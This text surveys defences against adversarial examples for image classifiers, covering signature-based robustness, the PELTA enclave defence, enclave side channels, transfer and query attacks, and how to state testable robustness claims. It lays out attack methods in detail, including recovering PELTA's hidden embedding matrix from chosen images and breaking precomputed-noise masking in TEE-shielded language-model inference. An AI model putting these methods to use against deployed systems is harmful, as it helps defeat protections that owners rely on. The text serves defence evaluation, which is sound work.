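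Computational robustness can be defined using a game. A challenger trains a classifier, draws a new input $x$, and gives the attacker $x$ and query access to the classifier. The attacker wins by returning an input within the perturbation budget that the classifier gets wrong. The classifier is computationally robust if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time can win much more often than the classifier errs without an attack.

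Garg and colleagues then constructed a classifier that meets this definition, using digital signatures. A signature scheme has a private key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures, and nobody can feasibly sign a new message without the private key. The construction starts from any classifier that has adversarial examples:

1. Attach a short signature of $x$ to every input $x$.
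2. Before classifying, check the signature with the public key, and reject the input if the check fails.
3. If it passes, return the original classifier's answer.

Changing only the signature achieves nothing, because $x$ and its correct label stay the same. An attacker who changes $x$ must forge a signature for the new version. With unlimited computing time, the attacker could find an adversarial example and then try every possible signature until one passed. Adversarial examples therefore still exist, but finding one is as hard as breaking the signature scheme.

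In the full construction, each input comes with its own public key, so the classifier needs no information beyond its training data. However, an attacker could try to substitute a public key whose private key they know. Garg and colleagues prevent this by storing the public key in an error-correcting code, so that replacing it would require changing more entries than the attacker's budget allows. They also constructed a problem in which the classifier must label every input. An attacker with limited computing time almost never succeeds on this problem, while one with unlimited time can reduce the classifier to guessing between two labels. Conversely, they proved that any such gap between the two kinds of attacker implies that certain problems are hard to solve even in typical cases, so the approach requires assumptions like those of cryptography.

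Neither block-wise shuffling nor LINAC has a proof of this kind. Finding an adversarial example for the signature construction requires forging a signature, whereas PBA broke shuffling without recovering the key or solving any problem that cryptographers consider hard. The signature construction's guarantee also requires that inputs are already signed and that the attacker can change only a limited number of entries. A photograph from a street camera has no signature, and an $\ell_\infty$ attacker may change every pixel slightly. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can help with practical problems such as image classification.

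In the signature construction, whoever produces the inputs holds the private key. The classifier contains only public information, so stealing it does not help an attacker. A keyed classifier, by contrast, has to use its secret on every image, so the key must be present wherever the model runs.

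## Testing a defence that keeps layers in protected hardware

The owner of a phone or car can usually read everything in its memory, including the key of a keyed model. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor designed to keep its code and data secret even from the device's owner and operating system. Intel's SGX and Arm's TrustZone are two common types. A defender can use an enclave to store a key or to hold some of the model's layers. The second option needs no special transformation of the image and leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

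### One model on many devices

*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber, 2023) introduces PELTA, a defence of this kind for federated learning, in which a server sends a model to many devices and each device trains it on its own data. The server then combines the changes into a new version and sends that out. The data never leave the devices, but every participant receives a copy of the model.

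A dishonest participant can copy the model out of memory and run PGD on it with full white-box access. Since all the devices run the same model, an adversarial example that fools the attacker's copy fools everyone else's too. Queyrut and colleagues give the example of an attacker who computes stickers that make other people's vehicles misread road signs. The attacker could also use adversarial examples during training to damage the next version of the model.

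PELTA hides only the first few layers in the enclave, because running the whole model there would take too much memory and time. TrustZone enclaves have at most about 30 MB of memory in some settings, and large vision transformers often exceed 500 MB. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, put the slowdown from running the whole model in an enclave at up to 50 times. PELTA's attacker is a restricted white-box attacker, who can run the model on any image and read everything outside the enclave. Queyrut and colleagues assume that the enclave cannot be breached.

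### The missing factor in the chain rule

If $h$ is the hidden first layers and $r$ is the rest of the model, the model computes $r(h(x))$. With $u = h(x)$, the gradient with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_x L = J_h(x)^{\top}\,\delta, \qquad \delta = \nabla_u L(r(u), y)\Big|_{u=h(x)}$$

The attacker has $\delta$, the gradient at the first visible layer, because the device computes it in ordinary memory. The missing factor is $J_h(x)$, the Jacobian of the hidden layers. The attacker could use this Jacobian if it were known, unlike the rounding filter's Jacobian in the earlier example, which was known but zero.

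For example, suppose the hidden layer turns two pixels into $u_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $u_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and the visible part computes the score $3u_1 - 2u_2$. The attacker sees $\delta = (3, -2)$. In terms of the pixels, the score is $x_1 + 5x_2$, so the true gradient is $(1, 5)$. An attacker who applies $\delta$ directly to the pixels raises the first pixel by 0.03 and lowers the second by 0.03, and the score falls by 0.12. With the true gradient, the attacker would raise both by 0.03, and the score would rise by 0.18.

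Protecting a layer in the middle of the network would not work. To train the earlier layers, the device has to pass the gradient back through the protected layer and out to them. The attacker can read it there and multiply it by the Jacobians of the earlier layers, which are visible, to get the gradient with respect to the image. If the protected layers come first, the device never has to output a gradient that the attacker could use this way, because training adjusts only the weights and doesn't need the gradient with respect to the image.

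PELTA also keeps the weights and intermediate values of the first layers in the enclave, because they can reveal the Jacobian. For a linear layer, the Jacobian is the weight matrix.

### What PELTA hides and how much memory it needs

The vision transformer ViT-L/16 first cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and multiplies each patch by an embedding matrix to get a vector of 1,024 numbers. It then adds one extra vector to the list and adds a position embedding, a learned set of numbers that encodes where each patch was. PELTA puts all these steps in the enclave. Queyrut and colleagues estimate that this takes 15.16 MB, counting weights, intermediate values and gradients, and covers 1.34% of the model. The embedding matrix has 786,432 weights, which take up 3.1 MB.

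For convolutional networks, PELTA hides the first convolution and the step or two after it. The memory estimates for these steps are less certain. For BiT-M-R101x3, a large convolutional network, the estimate is 65.20 KB, but *Pelta* (Queyrut, Bromberg and Schiavoni, 2023), an earlier and shorter paper, gives 16.95 MB. The hidden steps differ slightly between the papers, but too little to explain a 260-fold difference. The larger figure is more plausible, since the output of the first convolution alone takes almost 10 MB for an image 224 pixels wide. Protecting this network and ViT-L/16 together could therefore fill a 30 MB enclave.

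In both papers, the researchers simulated the enclave by withholding the hidden values from the attack. They did not run the defence on real hardware, so they have no measurements of speed.

### Results against a random stand-in

An attacker without $J_h$ needs another way to turn $\delta$ into a change for each pixel. Queyrut and colleagues gave their attacker a transposed convolution with random kernel values. This operation spreads each entry of a small grid over a block of a larger one. The attack is a form of BPDA whose stand-in function is not fitted to the step it replaces.

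The test of PELTA used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that each model had classified correctly, so every model would score 100% without an attack. The perturbation budget was 0.031, and PGD took 20 steps. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, first without PELTA and then with it.

| Model | FGSM | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 57.2 → 99.3 | 1.2 → 99.2 | 0.0 → 90.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 38.6 → 91.2 | 0.0 → 96.2 | 0.0 → 88.9 |
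| ViT-B/32 | 33.5 → 92.8 | 2.1 → 98.0 | 0.0 → 89.9 |
| ResNet-56 | 23.9 → 75.6 | 0.0 → 81.3 | 0.0 → 57.1 |
| ResNet-164 | 30.0 → 78.7 | 0.0 → 82.7 | 0.0 → 60.0 |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 84.8 → 90.9 | 0.0 → 74.1 | 0.0 → 57.3 |

With PELTA in place, one step of FGSM did more damage than 20 steps of PGD on four of the six models. Athalye and colleagues list this as a sign that a gradient attack is failing, and one would expect it when the attack's direction comes from random numbers.

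APGD was the strongest attack on every model. Queyrut and colleagues attribute this to its sophistication. A more specific reason may be that the attacker can still run the whole model forward and see the loss. Because APGD returns to its best point so far, it can keep the steps that happen to help, even if their directions are nearly random. Square Attack makes much better use of the same information, but the evaluation did not include it. Queyrut and colleagues acknowledge that PELTA offers no protection against black-box attacks.

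They also tested ViT-L/16 and BiT-M-R101x3 as a pair, choosing one at random to classify each image. The Self-Attention Gradient Attack is designed for such pairs and follows a weighted sum of both models' gradients. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Attack | ViT-L/16 | BiT-M-R101x3 | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack, nothing hidden | 28.1 | 25.2 | 27.2 |
| Gradient attack, ViT layers hidden | 99.2 | 0.3 | 49.7 |
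| Gradient attack, BiT layers hidden | 14.1 | 78.9 | 46.4 |
| Gradient attack, both hidden | 99.5 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| Random noise, nothing hidden | 99.5 | 98.8 | 98.9 |

When PELTA protected only one model, the attack concentrated on the other and almost always fooled BiT. With both protected, the attack was no more effective than random noise, so the pair's 98.8% accuracy is very little evidence of how it would fare against an attacker with a usable direction. On ImageNet, where the budget was twice as large, the attack with the random kernel reduced the pair's accuracy to 87.0%, compared with 100% under random noise.

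The random kernel worked better on convolutional networks than on transformers. Queyrut and colleagues explain that $\delta$ still has the layout of an image after a convolution, so it keeps some information about which pixels matter. They suggest hiding more layers of convolutional networks.

### The case against a trained stand-in

Queyrut and colleagues give two reasons for not testing a stronger stand-in. The server keeps sending out new versions of the model, so the attacker has limited time and passes before their copy is out of date. They also assume the attacker knows nothing about the hidden weights and would have to train a stand-in from scratch. Training one gets harder as the hidden part grows, and they argue it would eventually take as much computing power as the federated system itself.

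The time limit matters less once training ends, because PELTA is meant to stay in place after deployment, when the model may not change for months. Even during training, an adversarial example made for one version of the model may well fool the next.

The argument about how much training the attack needs is sound for a large hidden part, but an enclave's small memory keeps the hidden part small. In ViT-L/16, the hidden part consists of one matrix and some constants, so a single linear layer could reproduce it exactly. A participant in federated learning also has suitable training images. Parametric bypass approximation, the attack that broke block-wise shuffling, needs little more than a hidden part that is easy to reproduce and images to train on. PELTA's attacker also has more information than LINAC's, because they can train the stand-in to match the real model's values in its visible layers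 as well as the correct labels.

The earlier paper cites Sitawarin and colleagues' results as evidence that trained stand-ins have limits. But imitating one fixed matrix is much easier than imitating BaRT's random transformations.

The assumption that the attacker knows nothing about the hidden weights is also doubtful. ViT-L/16 and BiT are public pre-trained models, so a project that fine-tunes one starts from weights that anyone can download. Both PELTA papers leave attacks that use these public weights for future work and note that a defender could avoid them by training its own first layers.

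### Solving for a patch embedding

An attacker who can read the enclave's output may not need to train anything. The following count is an illustration and does not come from the PELTA papers. A 224 by 224 image contains 196 patches, each with $16 \times 16 \times 3 = 768$ input values. For the patch $x_p$ at position $p$, the enclave returns

$$u_p = E^{\top}x_p + c_p$$

where $E$ is the embedding matrix and $c_p$ is a constant for that position, made up of the position embedding and any bias. The attacker could find $E$ as follows:

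1. Submit a blank image, in which every input value is zero. The output is $c_p$ for all 196 positions.
2. Submit four other images and subtract $c_p$ from each output vector. This gives $4 \times 196 = 784$ patches together with the value of $E^{\top}x_p$ for each.
3. Solve the linear equations. Each output number depends on 768 unknown weights, so 784 patches are enough, provided that at least 768 of them are linearly independent. Three images would give only 588.

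The attacker can choose images that make $E$ easy to recover, whereas patches from photographs may be too similar to one another to determine it. If a patch has a single nonzero value, its output vector minus $c_p$ is that value times one row of $E$. With every row recovered this way, the attacker could compute $E\delta_p$ for each patch, which is the exact gradient, and run ordinary PGD.

*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same weakness for convolutions. An attacker who can see both the input and the output of a hidden convolution can collect input-output pairs and solve for its weights. If the enclave hides several layers with nonlinear steps between them, the attacker can use the pairs to train an imitation of those layers.

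Queyrut and colleagues expected their choice of layers to prevent exact recovery. In every model they hid either two learned steps or one that cannot be inverted, such as the weight standardisation in BiT, which rescales each filter before using it. But an attacker who wants a gradient does not need to recover everything. In ViT-L/16, the second learned step only adds a constant, which does not affect the Jacobian. In BiT, the gradient depends on the rescaled filters, not the originals, and solving the equations would give the attacker the rescaled filters. The ResNets are slightly harder because their hidden part ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, but each positive output still gives the attacker a linear equation.

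A more serious obstacle is that PELTA's design also keeps the outputs of hidden layers in the enclave. This works for values passed between hidden layers, but the last hidden layer has to send its output to the visible part of the model. Queyrut and colleagues include extracting this output from the enclave in their discussion of overhead. Their simulation withheld the output from the attacker, but they do not explain how a real device would withhold it.

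The first visible step in a ViT is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of each patch's vector and divides by its standard deviation. If the enclave did this too and released only the result, the attacker could treat each patch's mean and standard deviation as extra unknowns. The equations would remain linear, and a few more images would probably be enough to find $E$ up to a scale and a shift that the normalisation removes anyway. The enclave would also have to release the unnormalised vectors, because a ViT adds them back in after its first attention step. A defender could avoid releasing them by moving the whole first block into the enclave, but this would take more memory.

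### Filling in hidden layers from a public model

Nobody appears to have published an attack on PELTA. The closest evidence comes from studies of other systems that split a network between an enclave and an ordinary graphics processor, mostly to stop users from copying the model.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues reviewed defences that keep some layers in protected hardware and attacked five representative designs. Their attacker downloads a public pre-trained model with the same architecture as the target and copies the target's visible layers into it, so only the layers hidden in the target keep their public weights. The attacker then queries the target, which returns only labels, and trains this hybrid on the answers. The number of queries is less than 1% of the size of the training set.

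Serdab, one of the designs, hides the first four layers, though it was meant to protect users' data rather than the model. The table shows the stolen copy's percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Model | Nothing hidden | First four layers hidden | Everything hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 83.72 | 63.58 | 24.38 |
| ResNet18 | 95.91 | 93.94 | 19.88 |
| ResNet34 | 91.05 | 30.88 | 12.07 |
| VGG16 | 92.95 | 91.34 | 14.62 |
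| VGG19 | 92.59 | 86.87 | 10.90 |

For three of the five models, hiding the first four layers lowered the stolen copy's accuracy by less than six points. ResNet34 was a clear exception on this dataset, but not on the other three. Across all 20 combinations of model and dataset, copies stolen with those four layers hidden were on average 4.10 times as accurate as copies made with everything hidden, compared with 4.57 times when nothing was hidden.

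Zhang and colleagues also computed PGD examples on the stolen copies and tried them on the real models. They then measured how much of the computation had to move into the enclave before these examples worked no better than they did with the whole model hidden. Designs that hide layers from the input side onwards had to move all of it in 17 of the 20 cases.

The tests used convolutional networks and did not include PELTA. But PELTA's ViT version hides less than Serdab does, and an attacker can start from the same public models. As a simple first test, an evaluator could replace the hidden embedding matrix with the public one and run PGD through it. If fine-tuning has barely changed the matrix, this would give almost the true gradient without any training.

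Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness to training the whole model on private data before choosing which part to hide, because every layer then contains private information. Their alternative, TEESlice, starts with a public model that stays outside the enclave and never changes. The defender adds small private layers, trains only those, and runs them inside the enclave. In the longer 2024 study, the enclave ran an average of 3.44% of the computation, and stolen copies were 1.32 times as accurate as those stolen when the whole model was hidden.

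PGD examples made on those copies fooled the real models on 1% to 27% of images, about the same range as when the enclave held the whole model. The defence works well against theft, but it only limits the attacker to what a black-box attacker with few queries could do, and does not make the model robust.

### Side channels and reused noise

All of these studies assume that the enclave does not leak its contents. Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, recovered every first-layer weight and bias of a small network with 11 inputs from an Intel SGX enclave. They used a side channel, which is information that a program leaks indirectly as it runs. Common code for activation functions such as the sigmoid takes different paths for different inputs, and someone who controls the operating system can see which parts of memory the enclave uses. The researchers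 varied the input, watched for the path to change, and worked out each weight to within 1% on average, with about 20 queries per weight.

The network was tiny, and PELTA uses TrustZone, which works differently from SGX. The hidden part of a ViT also contains no activation function, so this particular leak may not arise there. But the result shows that an evaluator cannot take the enclave's security for granted, so a claim about PELTA should state that it assumes a secure enclave.

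In other designs, the enclave masks values by adding random noise before sending them to the graphics processor, then subtracts the noise's effect from the result. This could prevent the attacker from reading a hidden layer's output, but it works only when the outside computation is linear, so the enclave has to handle the nonlinear steps. Another drawback is that computing the effect of fresh noise takes as much work as computing the layer itself.

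To save time, some designs prepare a small set of noise vectors in advance and mix them in new proportions for each query. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, showed that this breaks the protection. If the set has ten vectors, for example, the noise always stays within the ten dimensions they span. An attacker who collects enough outputs can identify those dimensions and separate the noise from the signal. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of a language model with 8 billion parameters in about six minutes, without any leak from the enclave.

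Designers have continued to propose repairs. In *MirageNet*, Zheng, Li and Ding (2026) attribute earlier failures partly to the similarity between a fine-tuned model's weights and the public weights it started from, which lets an attacker undo simple disguises. Their scheme splits each convolution filter into pieces, mixes in decoys and shuffles the order. They report that it makes model theft no more effective than random guessing. However, the scheme removes its masking noise using values computed in advance, which resembles the shortcut that Saini and colleagues exploited. Nobody appears to have tried that attack on it.

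## Testing a hidden model through substitute models and queries

An attacker who can neither read nor reconstruct a model's hidden parts is left with transfer attacks from a substitute model and query attacks, which rely on the target's outputs.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for the damage that a transferred example does. Let $\hat g$ be the gradient of the substitute's loss at an image and $g$ the gradient of the target's loss. With an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the attacker moves the image a distance $\varepsilon$ along $\hat g$. If the target's loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by

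$$\Delta L = \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g^{\top} g}{\|\hat g\|_2} = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_2 \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker follows $g$ itself, so the angle is zero and the loss rises by $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box effect that survives the transfer.

Suppose the target's gradient for a two-pixel image is (3, −2) and the substitute's is (2, 1). The cosine between them is about 0.5, so under an $\ell_2$ budget the transfer attack is about half as effective as a white-box one. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03, the attacker uses only the signs of the substitute's gradient and raises both pixels by 0.03. This raises the target's loss by about 0.03, while a white-box attacker would raise it by about 0.15.

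Two unrelated directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A cosine of 0.2 between the gradients of the substitute and the hidden model would mean that the models have a lot in common, but the attacker would still need five times the perturbation budget to match a white-box attack.

The formula fails on models with masked gradients because their loss is not linear over the whole perturbation budget. When the gradient $g$ is zero, the formula predicts that no attack can do any damage, yet adversarial examples made on a substitute model fooled distilled networks.

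Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on pictures of the digits 8 and 9, using substitutes and targets trained on different images. Pairs with a higher cosine had a transfer error closer to the white-box error. Substitutes trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well as the others, and simpler models generally made better substitutes because their loss surfaces are smoother. An attacker without the target's gradient cannot measure the cosine, but a defender can if the gradient is usable, and can then look for the public models that would make the most dangerous substitutes.

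The cosine is the same in both directions, but *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that examples may transfer easily from model A to model B and poorly from B to A. One reason is that the size of $g$ depends on the target. Another is that a rough loss surface can lead the attack to a peak that exists only on the substitute. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) found that the two models' gradients can also diverge after the first few steps of an attack, so a longer attack does not necessarily transfer better.

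### One public purifier against eight others

Wang, Zheng and colleagues used transfer attacks in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* to test whether keeping a purifier secret protects the classifier behind it. All their targets used the same ordinary ResNet-50 classifier, which the attacker knew. The attacker did not know the purifier and saw no outputs from the target. The attack ran PGD with EOT on a single substitute, the same ResNet-50 behind the small public diffusion purifier described earlier, and took 2.3 minutes per image.

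The perturbation budget was 4/255. Many transfer studies allow 16/255, which can cause errors just by degrading the image. When Wang and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the substitute model to attack ordinary classifiers, the best of seven transfer attacks succeeded on 71.9% of images at 16/255 but only 14.3% at 4/255.

The table shows the percentage of 500 images that each purified model got wrong at 4/255, depending on where the attacker computed the examples.

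| Hidden purifier | No attack | Bare classifier | Substitute with a blurring filter | Substitute with the diffusion purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 13.0 | 31.4 | 100.0 (same filter) | 94.2 |
| Gaussian noise and filter | 11.0 | 32.8 | 100.0 | 96.2 |
| JPEG | 10.6 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 4.8 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 63.6 |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6 | 24.8 | 44.4 | 80.8 |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 58.0 |
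| DCDefense | 4.4 | 6.0 | 9.8 | 69.6 |
| SSNI | 2.2 | 6.2 | 13.2 | 91.2 |

The paper reports an average success rate of 80.4% for the diffusion substitute. This average includes the classifier with no purifier, at 87.6%; the eight purifiers alone average 79.5%. The rates also include images that the purified models misclassified without an attack, although the paper says it used only images that every system classified correctly. Neither point changes the result much. Distortion does not explain the result either, since the attack averaged 82.3% at 16/255 even when it had to produce a chosen wrong class.

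An evaluator who attacked only the bare classifier would have thought DiffPure and ContrastDiff almost invulnerable. Using the blurring filter as a substitute for them worked little better. Wang and colleagues explain that a weak purifier lets through many changes that a stronger one removes, so an attack developed on the weak one comes to rely on changes that fail against the stronger one. They also added random noise to images and mapped which pixels still reacted after purification. The maps were similar for every pair of purifiers, which suggests that the purifiers leave the same regions open to attack. But the maps do not show which changes in those regions would fool the classifier.

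These results apply to a secret purifier in front of a known classifier. Wang and colleagues argue that sharing the classifier does not guarantee transfer, and the failure of the blurring filter supports this. Hiding the classifier as well might still help a great deal, though the study did not test this. Without purifiers, PGD examples from the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary classifiers on only 2.8% of images at this budget.

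Attacks also transferred much less well between four adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures. White-box PGD fooled these classifiers on 14% to 42% of images, but adversarial examples made on one classifier fooled another on an average of 5.8% of images. The paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", therefore describes the purifiers much better than these classifiers.

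### Matching the substitute to the target

Even 5.8% is high compared with an ordinary substitute's success rate against an adversarially trained model. In the same study, adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained model with the same architecture on only 0.4% of images.

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) measured this effect using nine transfer attacks and 181 models. Their defended models came from RobustBench, a public collection of models built to resist attacks. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives the average accuracy loss in percentage points, using the defended substitute of median robustness.

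| Target | Ordinary substitute | Defended substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | 71.4 | 20.9 |
| Defended, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| Ordinary, ImageNet | 33.2 | 8.2 |
| Defended, ImageNet | 1.7 | 4.2 |

Attackers did better when their substitute matched the target. Earlier benchmarks used only ordinary substitutes, so they understated the danger to defended models. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from an ordinary substitute lowered defended models' accuracy by 4.61 points, while the best from a defended substitute lowered it by 17.19 points, or 3.73 times as much. On ImageNet, the drop was a little over twice as large with a defended substitute.

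Fenaux and colleagues tried ten more defended substitutes, spread evenly from least to most robust, and found no consistent relation between a substitute's robustness and how well its examples transferred, so the substitute did not have to be particularly robust.

Gradient alignment helps explain why matching works. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared the gradients of several models on 1,000 ImageNet images. The gradients of adversarially trained targets were closer to those of adversarially trained substitutes than to those of ordinary substitutes, even when the architectures were very different.

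### The case for obscurity

If attackers gain by choosing a substitute that matches the target, a defender might gain by not revealing whether the target is defended. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to work out how much. The attacker chooses a substitute model and the defender chooses a target model, each either ordinary or defended. The attacker's payoff is the target's error rate. These are the payoffs, in per cent, for one of the attacks, VNI-FGSM, on ImageNet.

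| | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary substitute | 58.2 | 30.0 |
| Defended substitute | 34.8 | 36.4 |

A defender who reveals which type of model is in use does best with a defended model. The attacker then picks a defended substitute and causes an error rate of 36.4%. A defender who keeps the choice secret can pick at random, using an ordinary model 21.5% of the time and a defended one otherwise. The expected error rate is then 36.1% whether the attacker's substitute is ordinary or defended, so secrecy lowers it by 0.34 percentage points.

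Across the nine attacks and two datasets, secrecy helped in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the benefit was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can harm security even if it reveals only that a model is defended.

The gain is small, and it comes from choosing between models at random rather than from hiding the policy. The transparent version of the game requires the defender to commit to one type of model. But in a zero-sum game, a defender can announce the odds of the best random strategy without losing anything. The defender could reveal that they use an ordinary model 21.5% of the time, as long as nobody knows which model will handle the next image. Evaluators already allow this kind of secret random draw, and it gives no reason to conceal how the defence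 works.

The gain from mixing models also depends on counting every error, including those made without an attack. On ImageNet, ordinary models misclassified 24.2% of unattacked images and defended models 28.3%. In the example, the attack from a defended substitute raised the error rate by 10.6 points for ordinary models and 8.1 points for defended ones. If only errors added by the attack count, the defended model is the better choice against either substitute, so there is no reason to mix. The game also limits the attacker to one type of substitute per image, though a real attacker could compute a single example against both.

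### Defences that distort the answers

Query attacks don't require the attacker to choose a substitute model. They also now need far fewer queries than SPSA, which used hundreds of thousands per image in the test described earlier. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, ran Square Attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with a limit of 1,000 queries and a maximum perturbation of about 13/255. The attack succeeded on 99.4% of images, after 112 queries on average.

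Some defences alter the model's output probabilities to try to make these queries less informative. The table compares several of these defences on that classifier. SignHunt, another query attack, searches for the signs of the gradient's entries.

| Defence | What it changes | Square Attack succeeds | SignHunt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Input noise | Adds random noise to the image | 80.5% | 66.5% |
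| Output noise | Adds random noise to the logits | 64.1% | 38.8% |
| Random logit scaling | Multiplies the logits by a random factor from 0.5 to 10 | 47.3% | 21.1% |
| AAA | Reshapes the scores so that small improvements can look like setbacks | 43.4% | 32.1% |
| Gradient confusion | Chooses probabilities that point the attacker in a wrong direction | 30.7% | 14.5% |

The last of these is the defence that Javeri and colleagues propose. Query attacks usually try to reduce the margin $m(x)$, the gap between the two highest probabilities. The defence replaces the true probabilities $p$ with altered ones $\tilde p$, so the attacker sees a different margin, $\tilde m(x)$. It chooses $\tilde p$ by approximately solving

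$$\min_{\tilde p}\; \left\langle \nabla_x m(x),\, \nabla_x \tilde m(x)\right\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde p - p\|_1 \le \xi$$

and keeps the top label the same. The aim is for the visible margin to fall in directions that do not reduce the real one. No exact solution is practical, because the gradient of $\tilde m$ depends on the altered output that the defence is trying to find. Javeri and colleagues therefore assume that the altered logits respond to changes in the image in the same way as the originals.

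Javeri and colleagues proved that, for small steps in random directions, a search like Square Attack wrongly keeps or discards a change with a probability of at least about $\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle in radians between the true and visible gradients. On ten ImageNet images, they measured angles between 24.5° and 84.4°. Many were near 50°, where at least about 28% of the search's decisions would be wrong.

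But all these angles are below 90°, so following the visible direction still reduces the margin. By the cosine rule for substitutes, a direction that is 50° off has 64% of the true direction's effect. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle was only 25° to 28°. The defence therefore slows the attacker, and the success rates in the table depend heavily on the limit of 1,000 queries.

Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks on a vision transformer for ImageNet. Square Attack with EOT, which averaged ten answers per query, succeeded on 24.0% of images. Pendulum, which reverses its search direction when progress stalls, succeeded on 30.1%. Ordinary Square Attack had already succeeded on 33.8% against the same defended model, so neither attack was well adapted to this defence. Averaging cannot help because gradient confusion is deterministic and returns the same answer all ten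 times. Pendulum is a better test of AAA, against which it raised the success rate from 26.7% to 40.5%.

A more obvious test would be an attack that uses only the top label, which the defence never changes, but Javeri and colleagues did not report one. An attacker could also use a substitute model to choose perturbation directions and the target's label only to check whether an example works. More queries are worth trying too, as are larger steps, because the proof's guarantee weakens as the steps grow.

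Users of the model also receive the distorted probabilities. The limit $\xi$ was 0.5, but on ImageNet the average distance between the true and returned probabilities was 0.58, presumably because the defence rescales its result afterwards. A distance of 0.58 means that 29 percentage points of probability have moved from some classes to others. For someone who needs only the label, the only drawback is that the defence makes the model about 15% slower, but the probabilities are much less useful as a measure of confidence.

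### What secrecy costs an attacker

Djilani and colleagues' results show how much secrecy can add to a model that is already fairly robust. The next table gives attack success rates against Swin-L, a large adversarially trained transformer, on ImageNet at 4/255. BASES combines several substitutes and uses the target's answers to adjust how much weight each one gets. GHOST uses randomly modified versions of one substitute and makes no queries.

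| What the attacker has | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The target's weights | AutoAttack | 26.0% |
| The target's answers and some adversarially trained substitutes | BASES | 12.6% |
| The target's probabilities | Square Attack | 8.7% |
| An adversarially trained substitute | GHOST | 8.2% |
| The target's top label | SignFlip | 1.7% |
| The target's answers and ordinary substitutes | BASES | 1.3% |
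| An ordinary substitute | GHOST | 0.5% |

Hiding the weights halved the success rate of the best attack. An evaluator who used only ordinary substitutes would have concluded that secrecy was ten times more effective than it was. The stronger version of BASES included Swin-B, a smaller model from the team that trained the target. A company that keeps its best model secret but publishes a smaller related model may therefore be giving attackers a good substitute.

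Keeping preprocessing secret can also make query attacks less effective. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), cited by Djilani and colleagues, found that unknown preprocessing made these attacks seven times less effective. The defender's advantage largely disappeared when the attacker took the preprocessing into account.

None of these figures is a lower bound on what an attack requires. A limit on queries does nothing against a transfer attack, and a new public model can suddenly improve transfer. The protection also depends on which model is hidden. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, BASES with ordinary substitutes fooled a hidden ordinary ResNet-50 on 81.1% of images, but a hidden adversarially trained ResNet-50 on only 2.8%.

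## Stating and checking a claim of white-box robustness

Attacks on Swin-L succeeded on 0.5% to 26.0% of images, depending on what the attacker had, so readers can check a claim that such a model is robust only if the claim states the conditions.

### What a testable claim contains

A claim is testable if a critic can refute it by producing a set of images. For a model that draws no random numbers, a claim of white-box robustness has the form

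$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\left[F(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]\;\ge\;R$$

Here $F$ is the complete defended model, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the $N$ test images and their correct labels, $\delta$ is the attacker's change, and $R$ is the claimed accuracy. The term in brackets is 1 if the model gives the right label and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum, an image scores 1 only if the model labels it correctly under every permitted change. A critic refutes the claim by finding permitted changes that fool the model on enough images to bring its accuracy below $R$.

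The formula has no term for the attacker's knowledge. It covers every change within the budget, including changes that nobody yet knows how to find. A restricted claim covers only the changes that an attacker could find without knowing some secret, so it has to specify what is kept secret.

The claim also needs to specify the dataset and the number of images tested. An accuracy near 50%, measured on 1,000 images, has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. Accuracy on unchanged images matters too, because a classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label never changes its answer under attack but is right only 10% of the time.

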